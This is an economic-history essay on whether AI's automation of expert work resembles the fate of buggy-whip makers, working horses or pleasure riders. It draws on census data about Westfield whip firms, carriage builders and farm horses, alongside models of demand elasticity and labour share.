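# Automation of expert labour and the comparison with buggy-whip makers and horse riding

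## The comparison and the ideas needed to test it

Expert labour is paid work that takes long training and that few people can do well. Examples include the work of eighteenth-century wheelwrights and clockmakers, and of today's radiologists, translators and research mathematicians. Machines have long been taking over parts of such work, not always starting with the easy parts. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that the Industrial Revolution wiped out the value of much artisan skill and at first left people with simple, gruelling factory jobs. Displacement is the loss of work that happens either because a machine does the work or because nobody wants the product any more.

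People who argue about displacement often compare a threatened profession to buggy-whip makers, farm horses or riders at the end of the horse age. These comparisons describe different events, though people use them interchangeably. A translator who believed one of them would plan her life differently from a translator who believed another.

### Whip makers, horses and riders

A buggy is a light horse-drawn carriage, and its driver used a long whip to prod the horse. The whip trade was ruined because drivers switched to cars and no longer needed whips, not because someone found a better way to make them. This loss of a product's purpose is called product obsolescence. Anyone who compares a profession to buggy-whip makers is therefore claiming that people will stop wanting what the profession produces.

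Farm horses lost their place in a different way. Farmers still wanted ploughed fields, but they used engines to pull the ploughs. In such a case, the harvest can grow without helping the horse. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role as the most important factor in production would shrink, just as the horse's role had shrunk until tractors replaced every horse. Leontief (1979) had already raised an objection to this comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, writing "But human beings are not horses", since people can reason and, in a democracy, vote.

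Riders kept their skill after riding stopped being an ordinary way to travel, and people now ride for pleasure. The mathematician Urs Schreiber (2026) uses this consoling version of the comparison in *Math in the Age of AI*, where he expects the "horse-riding" routines of mathematics to become recreation. This version leaves open who, if anyone, still earns a living from the skill.

### The career of a phrase

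Writers usually credit the buggy whip's fame to Theodore Levitt, a lecturer at Harvard Business School in 1960. Randall Stross, a business professor, did so in a January 2010 New York Times column, which the blog post *Schumpeterian Gales of Creative Destruction* (2011) quotes at length. Stross thought that without Levitt we would probably not mention whip makers even as a metaphor.

Levitt (1960) argued in *Marketing Myopia* that industries decline because their managers define them by a product instead of by what the customer needs. His main examples are railroads, Hollywood and oil, and he mentions whips only twice, in passing. The first mention is in a list of industries that went under. Later he calls the whip industry "the classic example" of an industry that watches its own product so closely that it misses what is making the product obsolete. "No amount of product improvement could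 stave off its death sentence", he wrote, but whip makers who had thought of themselves as being in transportation might have survived. He suggested that even a firm that saw its business as supplying a stimulant to an energy source might have switched to making fan belts or air cleaners.

The Harvard Business Review had sold more than 265,000 reprints of Levitt's essay by 1975, so the essay may well have helped to keep the phrase alive, but the phrase is older. In *Whipping boy?* (2010), the language columnist Jan Freeman reported many earlier uses. A handbook for foremen remarked in 1941 that low prices could not save the buggy-whip industry, The New York Times compared silent films to the whip in 1944, and The New Yorker had applied the joke to pyjamas by 1949. Freeman also found Levitt's argument in Eugene Von Fange's *Professional Creativity* (1959), published a year before the essay.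 Von Fange wrote that whip makers had failed to see that their real business was getting more output from whatever pulled the family vehicle.

The argument is weak as advice to whip makers. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg (2018), in *"Marketing Myopia" Myopia*, discusses a later version, in which the whip firms should have switched to self-starters. He objects that whips and starters shared no materials, technology, production process or distribution channel, and were connected only by somebody's idea of making vehicles move. Stross similarly objected that whip makers had only a minor part in a carriage trade built on wood and iron. Techdirt's *Buggy Whips Not The Perfect Analogy Of Businesses Disrupted By Innovation?* defends the old comparison against Stross because other firms of the period did adapt, but leaves open whether whip makers could have done so.

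A bigger problem with applying the phrase to workers is that Levitt was writing about companies. A whip company that switched to fan belts would have saved its name and its shareholders' money, but it might have dismissed every braider in the process. In a comment under Freeman's post, John Cowan sees nothing wrong with whip companies closing, since their investors can then put the money into something now useful. That seems right about money, but the question here is about workers, and a braider with twenty years in the trade can't move his skill so easily.

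### Tasks, substitutes and complements

A task is one piece of work, and an occupation is the bundle of tasks that make up a job. In Autor and Thompson's example, a plumber fixes pipes but also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains the trouble to the customer. Forecasts of job loss often assume that if a machine can do one task, the whole occupation will disappear. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu warn against this assumption in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* They argue that most jobs consist of tasks that somebody has to perform together, and that automating one of them leaves the rest.

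The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that looked doomed forty years ago because computers could do much of the work. Computers took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so employment fell by 32 per cent while wages rose by 39 per cent. Inventory clerks instead lost the skilled work of tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do that, and employment grew by 175 per cent while wages fell by 13 per cent.

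The pattern extends beyond two kinds of clerk. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) report that across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, automation raised wages and cut employment where it removed an occupation's inexpert tasks, and lowered wages and raised employment where it removed the expert ones. Their measure of expertise is indirect (a task counts as expert if its description uses specialised, uncommon words), so the exact sizes of these effects should be treated with some caution. Still, the result suggests that no case should be judged by headcount alone, because an occupation can grow while the skill that once defined it loses market value.

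A good or worker is a substitute for another if it can take the other's place, so its spread lowers demand for the other. The tractor was a substitute for the horse. A complement goes together with something else, so demand for that thing rises when the complement spreads and falls when it disappears. The whip was a complement of the horse, so whip makers lost their market as people used fewer horses, even though nobody had invented a substitute for the whip.

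The same machine can be a complement for one worker and a substitute for another. Autor and Thompson expect code-writing tools to relieve senior engineers of routine work, which makes their judgement worth more. They expect the same tools to take over the basic programming that was junior engineers' main contribution. The relation can also change over time. AI tools in customer service have helped new agents master the job sooner, but Autor and Thompson suspect that this may be a brief stage before full automation.

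### When cheaper work means more work

When a machine makes workers more productive, its effect on the number of jobs depends on how much more people buy when the price drops. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Demand is elastic if the figure is above one and inelastic if it is below.

The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out the link in a few lines. Let L be the number of workers and A the output of each, so that total output is A × L. If labour is the only cost and firms compete, the price p equals the wage divided by A. Customers buy the quantity D(p) at that price, and output has to match it. So:

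L = D(p) / A

If A rises by one per cent while the wage stays the same, the price falls by about one per cent and customers buy about ε per cent more, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Each unit also takes about one per cent less labour to make, so employment changes by about ε − 1 per cent.

Larger changes work the same way if the elasticity stays constant. Suppose that a machine halves the labour in each unit. The price halves, the quantity sold is 2^ε times what it was, and each unit takes half the work, which leaves employment at 2^(ε − 1) times its old level. For a trade that starts with 100 workers:

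| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Employment | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 100 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | 200 |

This result depends heavily on the assumption that labour is the only cost. If labour makes up half the cost of each unit and materials the other half, halving the labour lowers the price by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 2, the trade then sells 1.78 times as much with half the labour per unit, so employment falls to 0.89 of its old level even though demand is elastic. Jobs in that trade grow only if the elasticity is above about 2.4.

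Elasticity also falls as a product gets cheaper, which is Bessen's main historical point. When the price of cloth falls, people who could barely afford it buy a first set of clothes, then a second, then curtains. Eventually they have all the cloth they want, and further price cuts add little to sales. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so, leaving trade aside, the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. By what Bessen calls very rough estimates, the elasticity for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. All three industries added jobs for decades during rapid automation, then lost jobs as rapid automation continued.

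A recent simulation suggests that an elasticity of demand above one does not guarantee more jobs when AI fills whole posts. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers as well as people. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula would predict more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rises by 0.7 and 0.3 points. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case, but unemployment rises less when firms grow enough to keep their human workers. These results depend on the model's rules for hiring and firing, but they are consistent with Bessen's view that the response of demand matters a great deal.

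The formula stops applying once the machine does the whole job. Each unit then takes no human labour, so the total labour needed is zero however many units are made. Leontief illustrated this in 1979 with telephone operators. A million long-distance calls had once needed several thousand operators, then several hundred ten years later, and a few dozen by the time he wrote. He observed that output per operator would peak when one operator was left and become infinite on the day the company discharged her. By the same measure, the "productivity" of horses kept rising as tractors replaced them.

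Automation has very rarely eliminated whole occupations so far. Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 American census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. That is good evidence about those sixty years but weaker evidence about the next twenty, because Bessen expected the same from AI on the grounds that the systems of the time failed badly at many human tasks. He presented the work in 2017 and limited his argument to the following ten or twenty years, and most of the first ten have passed. Autor and Thompson, writing in 2026, treat a world in which human labour loses all its scarcity value as an extreme case, but one worth preparing for.

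Another reason the formula does not apply to whips is that elasticity measures how buyers respond to a lower price while they still have a use for the product. Cars took that use away, so the foremen's handbook of 1941 was right that low prices could not help. Riding for pleasure does not fit the formula either, because most riders now pay to do what coachmen did for wages.

### Five questions for every case

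1. What was replaced? It may have been a product, a single task or everything that an occupation did. Where the machine took only some tasks, it also matters whether those were the expert ones.

2. Who wanted the product, and would they have bought much more of it at a lower price? Some buyers want only the result. Others care that a person produced it, and a cheap machine is a poor substitute in their eyes.

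3. How fast did it happen? If careers last forty years and the ages in a trade are evenly spread, one worker in forty retires each year. Such a trade can halve in twenty years without a single dismissal, simply by taking on no one new. A trade that halves in five years can't.

4. Where did the people go? New kinds of work do appear, but Autor and Thompson find that they typically benefit different people from those whose skills have lost their value. Young people may bear much of the change before they have a trade to lose. The Irish Times' *If you think your profession is dying, it could soon be gone* (2026) notes that when trucks replaced horse-drawn wagons, it was mostly the young who adjusted. In the simulation at an elasticity of 1.5, too, reduced hiring cost people more jobs than dismissals did, 13.0 against 8.6 per run. A count of dismissed workers would miss most of that loss.

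5. What was lost besides income? Work gives some people purpose, company and esteem, and a pension replaces none of these. The work may also have had a joint product, a second output that came along with the one people paid for. A person who solves a problem usually comes to understand it, and a machine that delivers the same solution may leave nobody who does.

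## Whip makers and carriage builders in the United States

Carriage builders and whip makers in the United States lost their customers to cars. Carriage and wagon building employed tens of thousands of people across the country, while whips were made mostly in a single Massachusetts town. There are better statistics on the carriage trade, although the whip is the product that became proverbial.

### Carriages and wagons up to 1909

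Falling prices helped the carriage industry grow before the car arrived. According to a review of historian Thomas Kinney's *The Carriage Trade* (2004), a buggy cost $150 in 1860, while a lighter and better-equipped one cost $20 in 1900. Customers bought far more, much as Bessen's cloth buyers did, and the number of vehicle makers rose from 3,800 in 1879 to 6,200 in 1899.

Soon afterwards the trade stopped growing. The first three rows below come from the Census Bureau's 1910 census report, *The Carriage and Wagon Industry*, and the last two are ratios of its totals.

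| | 1899 | 1904 | 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishments | 6,792 | 5,588 | 5,492 |
| Wage earners | 73,812 | 77,882 | 69,928 |
| Vehicles made | 1,594,465 | 1,711,529 | 1,519,782 |
| Vehicles per wage earner | 21.6 | 22.0 | 21.7 |
| Average yearly pay | $455 | $493 | $538 |

Between 1904 and 1909, the number of vehicles the carriage industry made fell by 11.2 per cent and its number of wage earners fell by 10.2 per cent. The number of vehicles made per worker stayed about the same even though the factories had increased their engine power by nearly a fifth, so labour-saving machinery doesn't seem to explain the lost jobs. This ratio is only a rough guide, because many of the workers made parts or repaired old vehicles. The industry was in the early stages of product obsolescence. It was selling fewer vehicles, and the Census Bureau had no doubt that cars were the reason. Average pay for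 the remaining workers kept rising, at least before adjusting for inflation.

Cars don't explain everything in the table. From 1899 to 1904 the trade lost 1,204 establishments but gained 4,070 wage earners, which suggests that larger factories were taking work from small shops before cars had done much harm. Some village carriage shops may well have closed because of competition from factories in Indiana.

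The fall after 1904 also overstates the loss of work, because many carriage firms had turned wholly or partly to making cars and the Census Bureau had moved them into the automobile industry's figures. If a man fitted doors to carriages in 1904 and to cars in 1909 for the same employer, the figures could show a lost carriage job.

Even at face value, the national decline was gradual. If one in forty workers retired each year, the trade could in principle have shrunk by a tenth in five years without dismissing anyone. But in Connecticut the number of carriage workers fell by 61.6 per cent in those same five years, while in Illinois it grew by 13.5 per cent. Some of Connecticut's loss may reflect firms that switched to cars, or competition from the Midwest, but retirement can't explain a fall that large.

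### Who came through

Kinney told Randall Stross in an interview for the 2010 column on buggy whips that the trade had 13,000 businesses in 1890, according to the extract reprinted by the blog A Photo Editor. The Census Bureau had counted far fewer in 1889, at 5,111 establishments.

The most likely explanation is that the census left out small shops. For 1909 the Bureau excluded repair shops that built fewer than five complete vehicles a year. If it used a similar rule in 1889, its count would miss thousands of wheelwrights and blacksmiths who mended wagons and occasionally built one. Kinney's book also supports this explanation, because it gives 6,200 vehicle makers in 1899. That is close to the census total of 6,792, which includes several hundred parts makers, so he is very unlikely to have meant 13,000 factories. The census therefore gives little idea of what happened in the smallest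 shops, where one person was most likely to know the whole craft.

Kinney told Stross that carriage firms survived because they had technical expertise that was useful for cars, not because they thought of themselves as being in "personal transportation". He said that makers of carriage parts managed the change better than carriage builders did, and some were still in business in 2010.

According to census figures for 1909, the average maker of carriage parts employed 28 wage earners, against 10.8 at the average carriage builder, so it was probably better equipped to take on a new line of products. The Census Bureau also remarked that other industries could use many of the same parts. A maker of axles or cushions could therefore look for other buyers without changing its product, unlike a builder of whole carriages.

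### Westfield, the "Whip City"

Machines were plaiting whips in Westfield, Massachusetts, a century before cars ruined the trade. The National Park Service's *Sanford Whip Factory* (2008), a history written for the federal register of historic buildings, describes how women at first braided whips at home. In the early 1820s local manufacturers began to copy and improve plaiting machines they had seen in Boston and Providence. Around 1850 one of them, Hiram Hull, adapted a machine for making shoelaces and doubled his output.

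These machines gradually changed who made whips. In 1837 the trade employed 410 women and 154 men, and according to the National Park Service's *Westfield Whip Manufacturing Company* (1985), men did not outnumber women until 1865. Total employment hardly changed, from 564 people in 1837 to about 600 in 1870, although output had grown enormously. The size of that growth is uncertain. One estimate of the town's output is about two million whips a year around 1900, and another is 20 million in 1902.

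Westfield had 41 whip manufacturers in 1892, according to Jeanette Fleck in *This Week in Westfield History*. That December the largest of them, the American Whip Company, merged with fourteen others to form the United States Whip Company, according to the National Park Service's *United States Whip Company Complex* (1983). Other accounts give slightly different numbers. Nine months later, on 22 September 1893, the Duryea brothers drove their petrol-powered car through Springfield, nine miles from Westfield.

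The whip makers had little reason to panic. Production in Westfield peaked just before the First World War, and in 1919 the United States Whip Company still made 30,000 whips a day, or 85 per cent of the world's supply. By then most of its rivals had gone out of business or belonged to it, but the market for whips was about to disappear.

The whip industry collapsed after 1920, when Americans already owned eight million cars. Fleck reports that 15 of 42 whip companies were left by 1925, while the National Park Service puts the number at three in 1926. The counts may differ because only one includes branches and parts makers.

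The figures for workers are less reliable. The history of the Sanford factory gives 37 whip workers in the whole town in 1926, but also an output of about two million whips in 1928. In 1886 the factory needed 125 people to make about 2,400 whips and lashes a day. At that rate, 37 people would have made only about 200,000 a year, so at least one of the later figures is probably wrong. Still, the accounts consistently describe most of the trade disappearing within a few years, much faster than workers would have retired.

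### What the companies did next

Several whip companies adapted by making other products. According to the National Park Service, United States Whip set up a fishing-line business in 1923, using its braiding methods on fine silk instead of rawhide. During the Second World War, the same business made parachute cord and surgical sutures. Warren Thread, which had supplied thread for winding whip stocks, began supplying it for car upholstery. Another firm used whip-braiding machines to make dog collars.

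Levitt's advice to think of the business as transportation would have suited only some of these firms. The Independent Whip Company turned to spark plugs, lamps and other car accessories. The firms that switched to fishing line and dog collars found other uses for their braiding machines, which is closer to Kinney's point about technical expertise.

Standard Whip moved furthest from its old trade. It set up a subsidiary in 1915 to make novelties and had stopped making whips by 1924. For decades afterwards it sold party favours and supplies for carnivals and bingo games. It traded as the Advance Whip and Novelty Company until it closed in 2000.

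A worker who ran a braiding machine might have found work making fishing line, but finishing whips taught no skills for making party favours beyond the general habits of factory work. Mary Rickey, who had run the Franklin Whip Company until it closed in 1919, did make a successful move. She joined Standard as a forewoman and was its president within five years. But she was a manager, so her career is little evidence of what happened to the machine operators.

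Some conversions may not have been good for investors. United States Whip also started a golf-equipment company, which lasted only until about 1934. Shareholders might have done better to take their money out of whips in 1920 than to pay for a series of new ventures, but this is a guess without the companies' accounts.

According to the National Park Service, United States Whip turned parts of its main complex into shops, offices, a courtroom and a cinema between 1926 and 1928. Owners scrapped most of the town's whip machinery during the 1920s. The workers' skills were tied to that machinery and to whips, so their value was probably closer to that of the machines than to that of the buildings. Fleck lists United States Whip among the few firms still making whips in 1935, but by 1940 it had switched to fishing tackle.

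### The firm that still makes whips

Demand for whips never quite fell to zero. In 1945 Harold Martin, a newspaperman and former mayor, opened the Westfield Whip Manufacturing Company. When he took over an older whip business, he found more than a million dollars in unfilled orders. He sold to riders and the cattle industry, and relied on the experience of the town's old whip makers. The National Park Service reports that he had no competitors left in Westfield by 1948.

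Carol Martin, a later owner, learned the craft from her father. *The Westfield Museum is engaged in a long process*, in The Westfield News, reports that she still makes whips on machines from the 1850s, though with fibreglass and plastics in place of whalebone and rattan. A local official calls the whips a high-end product. Public money now helps preserve the site, including an $809,470 grant awarded in 2013 to secure the factory building, part of which is meant to become a museum.

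The Westfield News reported in *Dying art of whip making is still alive in the Whip City* (2019) that, at a demonstration in May 2019, Martin had one apprentice, who had started six months earlier. She feared that the art would be lost if the chain of teaching broke. So a few buyers can keep a product on sale for a century after its main use has gone, but they support very few makers, and the skill's survival can depend on whether one person finds a successor.

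### Why AI is a different case

The whip trade went through two kinds of displacement. In the nineteenth century, machines took over the braiding that women had done by hand, but customers kept buying whips. In the 1920s, customers stopped buying whips. The buggy-whip comparison refers to the second event, but AI usually resembles the first, because it makes the expert's own product, such as a translation or a proof, which people still want.

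United States Whip had 85 per cent of its market and no cheaper rival, but this didn't protect it because the market itself was vanishing. An expert who competes with AI may instead face a growing market in which people do a shrinking share of the work. Price would then matter, as would which tasks AI still can't do, a question that was irrelevant to a whip maker in 1925.

The warning signs also differ, because carriage builders could see trouble coming in their sales after 1904, whereas sales of translations might rise every year while translators lose their work. A healthy market for a product is therefore no evidence that the people who make it are safe.

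Some people who supply an expert profession may still be in the whip maker's position. A publisher of specialist dictionaries for translators, for example, sells a complement to human translation. If machines did the translating, hardly anyone would need the dictionaries, however cheap or good they were.

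## Working horses, and whether people could follow them

Engines did the horse's work more cheaply, so an expert who competes with AI is more like the horse than the buggy-whip maker. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how far the comparison holds.

### Growth alongside machines, then decline

During the first century of machines, the number of horses and mules on American farms rose fivefold, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 21.6 million in 1900, according to the farm census counts in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*. The MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee call the rise sixfold in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). City animals may explain the difference, since the 1900 census figures in Roberts's *Number And Value Of Horses* show another 2.9 million horses living off farms. Adding them makes the rise about 5.6-fold, provided that the 1840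 count already included city horses.

Railways were spreading during the same period, and the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes their effect in England. Trains replaced horses over long distances. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 only one was left. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, so trains increased demand for horses over short distances, and the use of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Brynjolfsson and McAfee joke that an observer in the early 1900s might have dismissed fears for the horse as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work for horses.

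Petrol engines could handle the short journeys too. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode report in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) that the number of horses and mules kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, then fell more slowly. The table combines the farm census counts with Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of tractors' share of pulling power on farms.

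| | Horses and mules on farms | Change since previous row | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −61% | 97% (1960) |

By 1954 tractors outnumbered the animals, at 4.69 million against 4.1 million, according to Southeast AgNet's *From Horsepower to Tractor Power*.

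### Why horses and tractors shared farms

Early tractors could do only some of a horse's jobs. Ford's Fordson of 1917 was small and cheap, but it sat too low to drive through growing corn or cotton. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Daniel Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 finding that tractors of this type could do 77 per cent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops such as corn.

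A tractor could do 38 per cent of the work on a corn farm, but buying one saved the farmer a horse or two at most. Five or six horses were enough to run the whole farm without a tractor, and he still needed four to six for the jobs the tractor couldn't do. Wheat farmers had more to gain. William White (2008) explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that ploughing took about 60 per cent of the power needed to grow wheat, so farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for the ploughing season.

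In 1925 International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a tractor with high clearance and adjustable wheels that could also work among row crops. Gross finds that tractors spread mainly through wheat country in the late 1920s and through the Corn Belt in the 1930s. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s, according to Olmstead and Rhode, most farms no longer needed horses. The variety of work horses did had protected them from replacement for about twenty years, until one machine could do it all.

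Many farmers used both animals and tractors during the transition. In 1940, 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and fewer than 5 per cent had only a tractor. About four in five tractor owners still kept horses or mules.

Falling prices also helped horses to survive. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half what it had been in 1915. Feed also became cheaper, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Both changes made it easier for farmers to put off buying a tractor. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had tractors in 1925, but the price of a horse had already halved since 1920. Some of the competition came from horses that tractors had displaced elsewhere. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part-exchange and shipped them to the South.

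### When a horse stops paying its way

Some invented numbers show how the decline worked. Suppose a horse earns its owner $300 a year and costs $200 a year to keep, which leaves $100. Raising a colt costs $500, and the grown horse works for ten years. Ignoring interest, it earns $1,000 more than its keep costs over those years, so breeding pays.

Now suppose that tractors reduce the value of the horse's work to $240 a year. The surplus over ten years is only $400, which is too little to justify raising another colt, but the owner of a grown horse still gains $40 a year by keeping it. Once the value of its work falls to $150, he loses $50 a year and has a reason to get rid of it. Cheaper hay might reduce the cost of keeping the horse to $140, and it would then be worth keeping until tractors improved again.

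Breeding should therefore fall well before the number of working horses does. Olmstead and Rhode tested this using the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. When the ratio fell permanently by 10 per cent, the number of colts relative to all horses and mules fell by roughly 7 to 9 per cent.

The census shows the same pattern. According to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*, farms had 1.20 million horse colts born in 1919 and 0.49 million born in 1929, a drop of 59 per cent. The total number of farm horses fell by 32 per cent between the 1920 and 1930 counts. With fewer young animals, the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

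Olmstead and Rhode treat horses as capital that farmers replace when it wears out, which puts the change at an earlier date. In the 1920s farmers were replacing horses with tractors, and by the middle of the decade horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of their investment in new power, though horses still supplied 60 per cent of the existing pulling power in 1930. A fall in breeding would not by itself have been enough evidence of this change, because breeding had also dropped in the mid-1890s, when horse prices fell without any threat from tractors.

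A profession replaces its members through recruitment, much as working horses were replaced through breeding. The number of people at work could therefore stay high for years after employers stopped training new ones.

Some economists argue that workers will always have a comparative advantage, meaning some task at which they are relatively less bad. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why this didn't keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50. The horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the cost of keeping the horse, the owner does better without it. Cheap feed only partly solved this, because a horse also needed a stable and hours of the farmer's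 time.

### Leontief's warning

Leontief used this history as a warning about people in his 1983 chapter, which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He rejected the assumption that workers who lose their jobs in one industry will necessarily find others after retraining. He considered it as invalid as assuming that displaced horses could necessarily have been put to another productive use. Lower wages could delay automation, just as smaller oat rations could have delayed the switch to tractors. The delay would be temporary, because machines can keep getting better and there is a limit to how little people can live on.

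His claim was narrower than the popular version, because it concerned workers who follow specific instructions. In 1983, he thought creative imagination was the one faculty machines seemed unable to replace, so scientists and artists were largely exempt.

In 1982 Leontief worried that unemployment was ending each business cycle higher than the last. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that the rate passed 10 per cent that year but later fell to 5.5 per cent or lower several times. The damage showed up instead in disrupted careers and unequal wages. The later falls in unemployment are good evidence against his timing. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a machine could do nearly everything, because the computers of those decades, like the Fordson, could do only part of the work.

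Brynjolfsson and McAfee agreed with Leontief that endless human wants don't guarantee people jobs. They noted that demand for transport had grown enormously without helping horses. They expected work to survive mainly because people want some things from other people, such as hospitality, coaching and counselling. They also pointed to human dexterity, common sense and skill at finding new ideas, but they were confident of these advantages only for about a decade, which ended in 2025.

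Their other reasons are that people can own capital, vote and revolt. They say that Leontief missed such important differences. This is a little unfair, because Leontief had mentioned the vote in 1979, and in 1983 he joked that if horses could have voted, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget.

### A researcher compares himself to a horse

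Andy Jones was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Horses*, a five-minute talk from summer 2025, he argues that steady technical progress can make workers obsolete suddenly. Engines improved for two centuries, he says, and then 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

The farm census shows a fall of 60 per cent in those years, whether or not mules are counted. Jones also says that 93 per cent of the 25 million horses alive in 1920 had disappeared "not very long after". That 25 million included 5.4 million mules, and the total had fallen by only 88 per cent by 1959. The decline took about forty years, twice as long as he suggests. His idea of a sudden change fits breeding better, because breeders cut back sharply within about a decade.

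He also gives evidence from his own job, part of which was answering new colleagues' technical questions. In 2024 he and other experienced staff answered about 4,000 a month. Claude began to answer some of them that December. Six months later, he was getting 80 per cent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at, by his estimate, a thousandth of his cost.

People evidently wanted far more answers once they were cheap and easy to get. This didn't bring Jones more work, because Claude could supply the extra answers without him. If his colleagues lost the same share of their questions as he did, staff were left to answer about 800 a month, less than 3 per cent of the total.

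This was only one task, and Jones still had the rest of his job. His company also builds the tool, and its automated research might speed up further automation. His experience shows how quickly a machine can take over a task, but not how long it takes to replace an occupation.

### Where the saved money goes

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) responds to the general comparison with horses in *You are not a horse*. He argues that demand for human labour would fall to zero only if none of the money people spend reached a worker at any stage of production. The price of a cup of coffee, for example, pays the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver and the people who built the lorry.

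When AI makes something cheaper, customers have money left to spend elsewhere. Albrecht argues that some of it will pay for human work. As goods became cheaper in the past, spending moved towards services, where employees receive a larger share of the value. Horses had no comparable industry to move into.

He illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and that the remaining 15 per cent of spending goes on things such as elder care and live performance, with labour making up at least 30 per cent of their value. Labour's share of all spending is then at least:

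0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

Albrecht calls 4.5 per cent the lowest possible bound, but that figure depends on the assumed 15 and 30 per cent. If labour gets about 60 per cent today and its share fell to 4.5 per cent, total spending would have to grow roughly thirteenfold to keep workers' total pay the same.

He takes seriously an objection from Philip Trammell, who expects a growing variety of AI-made products to draw spending away from human work. Original Coca-Cola once had half the soda market, but its share fell below 20 per cent as new drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it.

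Trammell's essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, also shows how scarcity could favour workers. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods, L the amount of human work, and u the satisfaction people get from both:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

People in this example could live very well without human work. But if prices reflect the satisfaction from one more unit, spending on human work is proportional to L × e^(−L), and spending on machine-made goods to 10K × e^(−K). With L fixed at 1, labour's share of spending rises from 9 per cent when K is 1 to 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them.

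This works only if human work provides something that machines can't. Machines could supply the pulling power that horses provided, and the main use of horses they haven't replaced is riding as a pastime.

Even if Albrecht is right, he has defended human labour as a whole, not any particular profession. If a company saves $1,000 on a translation and spends it on a staff dinner, some of the money still goes to workers, but to cooks and waiters rather than translators. Translators could lose their work, as horses did, while total employment holds up.

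### Protecting wages and protecting income

People who own property, such as shares, can receive income from it even if nobody will pay for their work. Most people own too little for this to help much. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of the population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of all wealth. They suggest sharing the returns from automation more widely, on the model of Alaska's oil fund. The fund paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014, a useful sum but far too little to live on.

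Voters could support limits on job-destroying technology, which would keep some people in paid work, or benefits for people who lose their jobs. Leontief preferred shorter working hours combined with public payments. He warned that raising hourly pay to make up for the shorter hours would give employers another reason to automate. A small profession has few votes, so it might win support more easily for benefits that cover everyone than for special protection of its own jobs.

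Retraining can give displaced workers a wage again. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who jokes that horses didn't start applying for factory jobs. People can apply for other jobs, but they need an employer who still prefers a person to a machine, and the new job may pay much less. A translator who becomes a waiter has a wage again but has lost the value of her training as a translator.

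People buy what the economy produces, but this supports wages only if they have an income to spend and spend it on things that people help to make.

People can also use better tools, which is a more hopeful difference from horses. In a comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches a model in which investors choose between equipment for human workers and machines that work alone. Under a standard assumption about labour's share, wages stay level only if the technology that helps workers improves a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If they improve by 2 and 10 per cent a year respectively, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year. Breeders made farm horses heavier and stronger, but tractors improved much faster.

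People are worse placed than horses in one respect. Breeders responded to lower earnings by raising fewer colts, so the supply of horses eventually fell to match demand. The number of people looking for work doesn't adjust this way. If a worker can earn only $150 towards living costs of $200, someone else has to provide the other $50.

### Teamsters, grooms and farriers

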